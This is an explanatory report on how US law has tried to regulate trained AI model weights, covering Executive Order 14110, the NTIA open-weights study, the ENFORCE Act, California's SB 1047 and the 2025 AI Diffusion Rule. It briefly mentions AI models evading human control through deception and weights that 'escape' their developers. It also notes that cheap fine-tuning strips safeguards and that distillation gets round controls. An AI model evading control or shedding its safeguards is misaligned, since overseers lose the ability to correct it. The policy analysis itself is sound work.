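# Regulating the trained weights of AI models: proposals, withdrawals and the gaps they leave

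## What model weights are and how export law classifies them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the plan of the calculations it performs, they make up the working model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run. Since 2023 politicians and officials have argued over whether the law should restrict who may receive such copies. The United States added a first restriction to its export regulations in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a confidential letter to restrict two models made by the company Anthropic. China drafted its own export controls in October 2026, and the United States formally removed its 2025 restriction the following month. Much of this history depends on a few concepts from American export law, most of which are older than the models officials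 now apply them to.

### From training run to file

The restriction of January 2025 was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers most controls on civilian exports. The rule opens by explaining how a model is made. Engineers first design the architecture and write it as computer code. At this stage the program runs, but its outputs are largely meaningless. The engineers then feed it large amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights, step by step, to improve the outputs. A single weight might only multiply an incoming number by 0.7 and pass on the product. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can tell what the model can do by looking at any single weight.

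Weights differ from a model's source code, training data and outputs. Programmers write source code, and other programmers can read it. The architecture and supporting code of many models are already public. Where they are not, the Bureau of Industry and Security observed, a competitor may find it much easier to reverse-engineer them than to train new weights. This is why the weights are the valuable part. Training data are needed to produce the weights but not to run the finished model. Outputs are the answers a user receives, which depend on the weights, but collecting even a million of them does not give the user a copy of the weights.

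Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in distillation, someone sends a trained model a massive number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The new model has different weights but acquires some of the original's abilities, so distillation offers a way around any control that applies only to the file containing the original weights.

The file itself is easy to move, even for a model that takes a large cluster of specialised chips to train. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion parameters occupies two terabytes. Quantisation, which means rounding the weights to a coarser scale, can reduce this to one byte per parameter and the file to one terabyte, usually with a small loss of quality. Either version fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries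 one gigabit per second, the smaller file takes a little over two hours to send and the larger about four and a half. BIS wrote in 2025 that thieves could send stolen weights anywhere in the world "instantaneously", which slightly exaggerates the speed for a file of this size, but the transfer would still take only hours.

### Sending, publishing and selling access

A developer can supply a model in three ways, and they leave it with very different degrees of control.

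A developer can send a model's weights to a chosen recipient, such as a cloud company that will run the model in its own data centre. The recipient can then run the model, alter it by further training, and copy it. Only contracts and security measures prevent the recipient's copy from spreading further.

A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Users can then study it, adapt it and run it on their own machines without asking the developer. The developer cannot take the model back or see what people do with it.

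A developer can instead keep the weights and sell remote access. A model supplied only this way is called a closed-weight model. The customer sends a question over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and the developer's servers send back an answer. The developer can turn customers away, watch for misuse and shut the service off.

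Remote access can also mean access to chips, which is a separate matter. A customer rents computing power in someone else's data centre and may use it to train their own model, benefiting from the hardware without importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally removed the control on weights, deals with this kind of access.

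### The statute, the regulations and the list

Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, sorts the American system by statute. The Treasury runs economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the State Department licenses weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls dual-use items, which have civilian uses but could also serve a military, a terrorist group or a weapons programme. Commercial AI falls into this category. BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For new controls on emerging technologies, Congress requires officials to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control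 would keep it from spreading.

Suppose a developer in California has trained a closed-weight model. It employs an Indian citizen on a work visa as an engineer in San Francisco, owns a subsidiary in Ireland, and sells API access to a bank in Brazil. What permission, if any, does the developer need from the US government?

The developer must first find out whether the weights are "subject to the EAR". Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the term covers all items in the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items, with some stated exclusions. The developer's weights qualify on two grounds, because they are in the United States and because they are of US origin. This gives BIS jurisdiction but does not determine whether the developer needs a licence.

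Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives the broad category and the letter after it gives the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. ECCN 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025 for the weights of certain closed-weight models, placed them in the computer category (4) and treated them as technology (E). An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the list is called EAR99. Most exports of EAR99 items need no licence, although Cremean points out that separate rules about who will use an item and for what still apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule that removed ECCN 4E091 took effect on 19 November 2026. Since then,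 weights that no other entry describes have been EAR99.

If an item has an entry, whether it needs a licence depends on the reasons for the control and the destination. A requirement may cover a few countries or the whole world. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which let exporters who meet published conditions ship without applying. The AI Diffusion Rule had one for companies based in listed countries that were close partners of the United States. Exporters who don't qualify for an exception must apply, and BIS decides under a stated policy. That policy may be "case by case" review, which leaves the outcome open, or a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal.

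### The employee, the subsidiary and the customer

The developer may export something to India by showing it to the Indian engineer, even if she never leaves San Francisco. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian, while US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and people can hardly read. Weights are about as unreadable, but if they are classified as technology (E on the list) rather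 than software (D), the object-code exemption does not help the developer. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to the weights is "probably" a release of technology. If the engineer only puts questions to the finished model, she receives answers but no weights, and her position is closer to that of the bank in Brazil.

Sending the weights to the subsidiary in Dublin is an export in the ordinary sense, despite the common ownership. If the subsidiary then forwards the file to a partner in Singapore, that is a reexport, and if it passes the file to another Irish company, that is an in-country transfer. Giving a Brazilian employee access to the weights in Dublin is a deemed reexport to Brazil, unless one of several exemptions for employees applies. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout,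 no third party has the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An encrypted backup in Ireland could meet these conditions, but a server that decrypts the weights there to run the model would not. The developer cannot avoid the rule by sending the encrypted file first and the password later, because handing over a password or key, knowing that it will cause an unauthorised release, needs the same permission as handing over the contents.

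Now suppose that the Irish subsidiary trains its own model from scratch in Dublin. The weights have never been in the United States, but the foreign direct product rule may still bring them under American law. This family of rules extends the EAR to certain foreign-made items that depend on US technology, and the standard example is advanced chips made abroad with US technology or software. In January 2025 BIS extended the reasoning to model weights by treating the data centre like a factory. If the subsidiary trained its model on controlled chips, the weights also became subject to the EAR, wherever it wanted to send them. The law firm King & Spalding summarised the result as a control on weights produced abroad with advanced chips that depended in some way on US technology or equipment. A note to the regulation added that the rule also covered foreign-produced weights after further training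 or quantisation. The extension to weights depended on ECCN 4E091 and has no effect without that entry.

The bank in Brazil sends questions through an API and gets answers, without receiving a file or a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed no new restrictions on API access in the AI Diffusion Rule. The dispute in June 2026 was over whether the government can treat such access as an export under the existing definitions.

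A developer can also post the weights on the internet. The published exclusion, set out in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, removes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on their further dissemination. Posting them on a public website is enough. A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but it no longer applies if a company decides to keep the results to itself. BIS has made exceptions to the published exclusion before, for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready to make a firearm, so it is debatable how far the exclusion protects open weights.

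### How BIS changes the rules

BIS can make a rule binding without first publishing a proposal, taking comments and answering them, as most federal agencies must. In the section of the U.S. Code (2024) headed *Administrative procedure*, Congress exempted nearly everything BIS does under ECRA from the general statute on rulemaking and from that statute's chapter on judicial review. BIS may still ask for comments, and it often does so through an interim final rule, which has legal force before the comments come in. The rule of November 2026 took effect the day it was published and gave the public 60 days to respond. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS did not require compliance with most of it until 15 May, which was also the last day for comments. The delay mattered because a new administration took office in the meantime.

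The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can suspend a rule just as quickly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of an unrelated rule by two months, again without prior notice or comment.

The quickest instrument is the is-informed letter, in which BIS confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. The item need not be on the control list, and other companies may learn of the requirement only if somebody leaks or publishes the letter. For foreign-made items, an official may even give the notice orally and follow it with a signed document within two working days. The drawback is that nobody outside the government can test the reasoning before the company has to obey. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an is-informed letter.

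### Why control weights, and why not

The case for control starts with what a recipient could do with the weights. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), relying on assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security, argued that advanced models could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons, by supplying protocols and troubleshooting help, and could support powerful cyberattacks. Rival armed forces could use them to plan faster and to improve logistics, electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Theft makes both dangers worse, because every site abroad that holds a copy is another place to steal it from, even in an allied country with sound export controls. Thieves don't apply for licences, so licensing can only reduce the number of sites and require their operators to guard them properly.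 BIS intended to attach security conditions of that sort.

Opponents answer that controls do considerable harm and may achieve little. Researchers rely on sharing models, and the deemed-export rule can extend a control to a laboratory's own foreign staff unless BIS exempts them. BIS conceded in 2025 that users abroad may discover beneficial applications that American firms alone would miss. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that excessive ones reduce American companies' revenue and market position overseas. In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule because it would drive other countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. They were objecting to the whole rule, most of which concerned chips, and the part on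 weights exempted open models and did not restrict API sales. Their objection to controlling weights is strongest where a foreign developer already gives away a model of similar ability, since a buyer whom the United States turns down can download that one instead.

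## 2023 and 2024: the first proposals to control weights

Between October 2023 and September 2024, American politicians first tried to regulate model weights. President Joe Biden required companies to report who held the weights of the largest models and how they protected them. Four members of the House of Representatives proposed giving the government power to license exports. California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to take precautions before training or releasing a very large model. None of these measures was in force by the end of January 2025.

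### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Members of Congress later copied the order's definition of a model weight.

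A dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests still met the definition if it had the underlying ability.

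Companies had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who owned and who possessed the weights, and their physical and digital protections. The reporting section set no minimum security standard, so a company with poor protections had to describe them but not improve them. The company could still sell, export or publish the weights.

Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers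 who rented computers to train a large model.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had never written the reporting duty into a statute, so Trump could end it without legislation. The week-old AI Diffusion Rule was issued under the Export Control Reform Act and remained in place.

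### The study of open weights

Biden had been more cautious about open-weight models. He saw "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and ordered a study. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises presidents on telecommunications and internet policy, examined whether and when the government should restrict the publication of weights. Its *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a notice of 26 February, set a 27 March deadline for public comments. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and published its findings on 30 July.

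The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), assessed open weights by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists. A danger counted only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones and greater than the danger from smaller models and other technologies, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and add to the danger from open models already in circulation, because nobody can recall those. Suppose a new open model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Holding back its weights protects nobody if a textbook explains it just as well, a closed model does so equally readily, or last year's open model already did.

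This test is a sensible way to avoid pointless bans, but each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of small steps could pass where a single large step would have failed. NTIA saw part of the problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already find on the internet. An attacker would also need materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them. The agency was less sure about future models, especially any trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data. It also worried about biological design tools, which help scientists design DNA sequences or organisms and can generate information that nobody has published.

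The evidence on cyberattacks was more mixed. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, and NTIA thought that in the near term open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. But attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit. Defenders also used open models, for instance by fine-tuning them to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company.

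The main difference between open and closed weights was that developers lost control of a model once they released its weights. A user can remove the model's safeguards by training it further, at far lower cost than training a new model, and then pass the altered version on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. But open weights also let universities and small companies study models they could not have afforded to train, and let hospitals and banks run a model without sharing their data with its developer.

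NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), advised watching for risks but not restricting the open weights of current systems. This advice applied to the models of mid-2024, and the agency acknowledged that its evidence gave little guidance about later ones. Researchers mostly test models that developers have already released, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release might come only after its release.

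The monitoring that NTIA recommended was meant to deal with this problem. The government would support research and, if appropriate, compel audits and disclosures, including from developers of closed models. It would set indicators and thresholds of risk in advance and measure how long open models took to catch up with the best closed ones. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability, officials could then estimate how many months they had before an open model matched it, and could restrict access or take other measures in the meantime. It is unclear whether any agency set up such systematic monitoring. NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and less than six months after the report came out, Trump revoked the order that had called for the study.

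### The ENFORCE Act

While NTIA was still working on its report, four House members proposed a licensing power. Republicans Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, on 8 May 2024. Their main concern was China. At the committee session on the bill, McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI with the Manhattan Project and wanted to keep sensitive technology away from the Chinese Communist Party.

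The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It named model weights as part of an "artificial intelligence system", which would have settled whether the statute covered a file of numbers. The President could then have required Americans, wherever they were, to get a licence before exporting a "covered" system.

The sponsors' interim definition of a covered system borrowed Biden's three examples of dangerous ability and widened them. A system would have qualified if someone could foreseeably modify it to gain such an ability, or if it resembled other models that had unexpectedly developed one. The definition included no compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

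The President could also have required licences for items "not subject to control" under the existing statute, which arguably included weights already published online. Requiring licences for published weights would have revived the free-speech questions that courts faced over encryption code in the 1990s. Licences could have covered services relating to a covered system and activities that supported its use or operation, so a company that sold only API access might have needed one.

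The sponsors also wanted to change the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars presidents from using their emergency powers to block exports of information or informational materials, except for material that export law already controls. That exception still referred to a 1979 act. The bill would have tied it to the 2018 statute, making it harder to argue that controlled weights were exempt information.

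The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, lists no later action. The full House did not vote on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It is not obvious why it went no further, given the margin in committee.

BIS added weights to the control list without needing the ENFORCE Act, creating ECCN 4E091 under the existing statute eight months after the bill was introduced. The bill's provision on services would have been more useful, since it would have given the government a stronger legal basis in the June 2026 dispute over remote access.

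### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, circulated an outline of his bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing. Opponents at that stage included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations.

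The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in its final text, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted as one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation counts, but not the dollar amounts.

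Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and protect the model against theft, including by well-resourced attackers. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have had to report any theft, accidental release or "escape" of the weights to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

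#### The dispute over the shutdown duty

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm among people who published or used open models. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that the "kill switch" and the safety tests could amount to a ban on open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), dated 1 July, Senator Wiener replied that he had never meant the duty to cover such copies and had amended the bill to make this plain. He was right, at least about the bill as it stood by then. The June version already limited the shutdown of "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, to those under the developer's control. The final text applied the same limit to the covered model itself. Wiener also argued that start-ups had little to fear from a $100 million threshold,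 and that injured people could already sue developers under ordinary liability law. He wrote that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disagreed in its letter of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It pointed out that some start-ups already raised more than $100 million to train models and that the computing power behind AI models was growing about fourfold a year. It compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. It also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. That reading is doubtful because the duties fell on a "developer", which meant whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning, and most people who adapted a model would have done neither.

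#### What publishing a model would have involved

A more lasting difficulty was what a developer had to establish before publishing weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) raised it in a joint letter of 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs a site where people download them. They supported the bill's general aims but objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" about what other people might do with a model. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also found the bill's definition of open source too narrow, because many developers publish weights with some legal or technical limits on their use.

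The legislature made further changes that month. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in liability law, instead of giving reasonable assurance. Fine-tuning would create a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million. A company officer would sign a statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The legislature also removed a provision in the June version that expressly allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, although courts could still issue injunctions. The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, these maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

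These were real concessions, but publishing weights would still have been riskier than selling access. A company that publishes weights cannot correct a mistake later, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model will be safe with people who may remove its safeguards. The bill required developers to test for this. But its definition of a derivative covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out the cheap fine-tuning that strips safeguards, which may have been a drafting error.

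Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, expected developers to stop publishing their models in response. In her letter of 7 August, released by the House Science Committee Democrats, she argued that small companies had access to advanced models only because large ones gave them away. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported the same fear about Meta.

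It is hard to judge how far this would have happened. The bill prohibited release only where the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable. Much like NTIA's test, it did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A cautious company might still have kept its weights private to avoid a dispute with the Attorney General over what was reasonable.

### The veto

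The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected mainly to choosing models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill took no account of where a system was used, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial but none to a small one making critical decisions.

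Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing. He did not mention open models, the shutdown duty or weights, so his veto did not settle whether a state should hold developers responsible for copies of their models that they no longer control.

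Newsom's objection to the threshold has some merit, and later drafters faced the same problem. But Wiener had set the threshold high largely to spare start-ups and academics, and a law that also covered small, specialised models would have regulated many more of them. Newsom did not explain how he would avoid that. The legislature did not override the veto, and a year later he signed a narrower law on the most advanced models.

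## January 2025: the first export control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first export control on model weights. The sponsors of the ENFORCE Act had failed to establish such controls by statute. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) ranked the rule among the Biden administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policymaking.

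Most of the rule concerned chips. Companies from 18 US partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while the existing strict controls still applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. BIS counted the chips of specially approved companies separately.

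The provisions on weights were shorter and newer. They never operated as intended, because BIS's next head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

### What the new entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights ("parameters") of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same threshold Biden had already used for his reporting requirement.

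The Bureau of Industry and Security used a one-layer network to show how to count training operations. For each item of training data, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes four more operations per weight. The total is therefore 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of data items. The same formula is a common approximation for large language models. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or word fragments (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26). The total included fine-tuning but not collecting or selecting the data.

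BIS chose training compute because it considered it a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities, but conceded that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold to exclude smaller models because companies already stored their weights all over the world and foreign developers offered models of the same size, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threatened national security.

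A developer might try to stay under the threshold by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so BIS wrote a technical note to cover this case. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished data written by a closed model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The new model's count is at least 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The note also covered a foreign company that copied an American model's abilities by questioning it, as long as the company trained on controlled chips and kept the resulting model private, but BIS would have struggled to find out what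 data the company had used.

### How open models changed the threshold

The entry did not cover published weights, or weights derived from a published model unless the extra training exceeded a set allowance. For example, if a company privately added 2 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total would exceed 10^26 but the new weights would still be exempt. If it added 3 × 10^25 instead, it would exceed the allowance and need a licence to export the new weights, unless it published them.

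BIS gave this allowance as 2 × 10^25 operations in its explanation of the rule, but as 2.5 × 10^25 in the control list entry. The list is the binding text, and its figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. The Federal Register's record of the rule lists no correction (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The allowance could also grow, because it was the higher of the fixed figure and 25 per cent of a second number that could change.

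The most unusual part of the entry was its moving threshold. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would be exempt, and the allowance for further training would rise to 7.5 × 10^25. To give exporters some certainty, BIS added that the threshold should not fall when training methods improved. Open developers could therefore raise it, but lowering it would require a new rule.

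The reasoning was that someone who wants a model for a dangerous purpose has no reason to steal a closed one if a better one is free to download. But the explanation and the entry again differ. In the explanation, BIS exempted closed models that were "less powerful" than the best open one, whereas the entry compares the number of operations used in training. A company with secret and very efficient methods could train a model well ahead of every open competitor, stay below the moving threshold, and export the weights freely. BIS knew such methods existed, because it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

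An exporter could classify its own model using any guidance published by BIS, or any technical opinions published by the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. It could also ask BIS to decide. *The Parting Blow*, a client summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, recommended asking BIS if an exporter found self-classification difficult or worrying.

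### Licences and security conditions

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence. BIS made one exception for staff, which let permanent regular employees of any nationality work with the weights without a deemed-export licence if their employer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. This would have covered the Indian engineer in San Francisco from the earlier example. The partners were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.

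How BIS would have decided on applications is less clear, because it described its policy in three ways. In one part of the explanation, it said it would apply a presumption of denial to every application. In a later part, it limited this to destinations outside the list and said it would apply a presumption of approval to the partners. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, another law firm's summary for clients, repeats this second version. The regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), uses the recipient's headquarters instead of the destination. It sets a presumption of denial for recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the list, and states no policy for anyone else.

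A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) would have spared many exporters from applying for a licence. It let them send weights to any company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in a listed country, even at a site in another country, unless that site was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* stresses that the exporter had to make sure beforehand that the weights would go to a facility with specific security measures.

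The data centre had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the most demanding level of the US government's programme for approving unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Its server rooms could have no windows. The centre also needed either round-the-clock patrols by guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a country under an arms embargo needed an escort to enter.

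Some conditions required the operator to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any interface leading to them. If the permitted rate would let someone extract all the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a two-terabyte file, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home connection. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with the security measures, eight months after they were due to comply with the rest of the rule.

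All of this applied only to copies abroad. Because BIS was writing an export rule, it did not require a developer that kept its weights in California to guard them, although a thief could send them from there just as easily. The nearest domestic equivalent was the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order.

The licence requirement also applied to weights trained abroad on controlled chips. BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without such chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with American technology. An Emirati company that trained a closed model in Abu Dhabi would have needed an American licence to send it to a partner in Egypt, and BIS would probably have refused.

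### Three transfers under the rule

Suppose an American laboratory had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, no open model had yet raised the threshold that far, and the laboratory wanted to put a copy in a Dublin data centre to give European customers faster answers. If its own subsidiary or an American cloud company ran the data centre and met the security conditions, the laboratory could use the AIA exception. It would keep records but file nothing with BIS in advance, because the exception required certificates only for chips.

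If the copy goes instead to an Emirati-owned cloud company in Dublin, the exception is not available and the laboratory has to apply for a licence. The likely decision depends on which of the three versions of the policy is used. The laboratory can expect approval under the destination test, because Ireland is on the list, but refusal under the binding text, because the cloud company's parent is in the Emirates. Yet the laboratory could send the same file to an American-owned data centre in São Paulo without applying for a licence.

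The laboratory could not use the AIA exception to send the copy to China, even to its own office in Shanghai. Encrypting the file would not help, because the exclusion for encrypted storage does not cover arms-embargoed countries such as China. If the recipient is a Chinese company, all three versions lead to a presumption of denial. The same is true if the recipient is the laboratory's own subsidiary and is headquartered in Shanghai, even though its parent is American. Only a branch office without its own headquarters would fall outside the wording of the binding text. The rule added no new restriction on answering questions from Shanghai over an API.

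The third transfer is to the Texas subsidiary of a company in Singapore, a country that was not on the list. The subsidiary rents a cluster from an American cloud provider, trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and receives the weights in Texas. Sending them to Singapore would be an export, and the licence application would face a presumption of denial. Showing them to an Indian engineer in the Texas office would be a deemed export to India. It would need no licence if the engineer was a permanent regular employee and the subsidiary had its own headquarters in Texas, even though the parent company is in Singapore.

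The rule also affected cloud providers. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions before going ahead, and the rule added number 28. It applied to anyone who supplied computing services to help train a controlled model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries. BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the weights would leave the country without a licence, and that the provider would then have aided and abetted a violation. The provider should therefore ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

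Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) reads the red flag as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export, which in effect restricted what American providers could sell to Chinese companies. ArentFox Schiff, more cautiously, thought it "could be a vast expansion" of the export rules, depending on what the Trump administration did with it. The wording supports the cautious reading. If the subsidiary in Texas replied that it would keep the weights there and sell access, or that it would publish them, nothing in the red flag required the provider to turn it away. Still, a provider's lawyers might well have advised against relying on a customer's word when the provider risked a charge of aiding and abetting.

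BIS set stricter conditions outside the United States. Foreign companies buying chips under the AIA exception had to promise to get permission before renting them out to train controlled models for customers from unlisted countries. The specially approved data centres faced a similar restriction, according to the text in AGORA, but they could sell API access and rent out chips for running models. BIS promised not to restrict those services unless it also restricted them on computers in the United States.

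### Why BIS controlled only closed weights

Part of the explanation is that in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model above the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Requiring a licence for publication would also have broken with the exclusion for published information.

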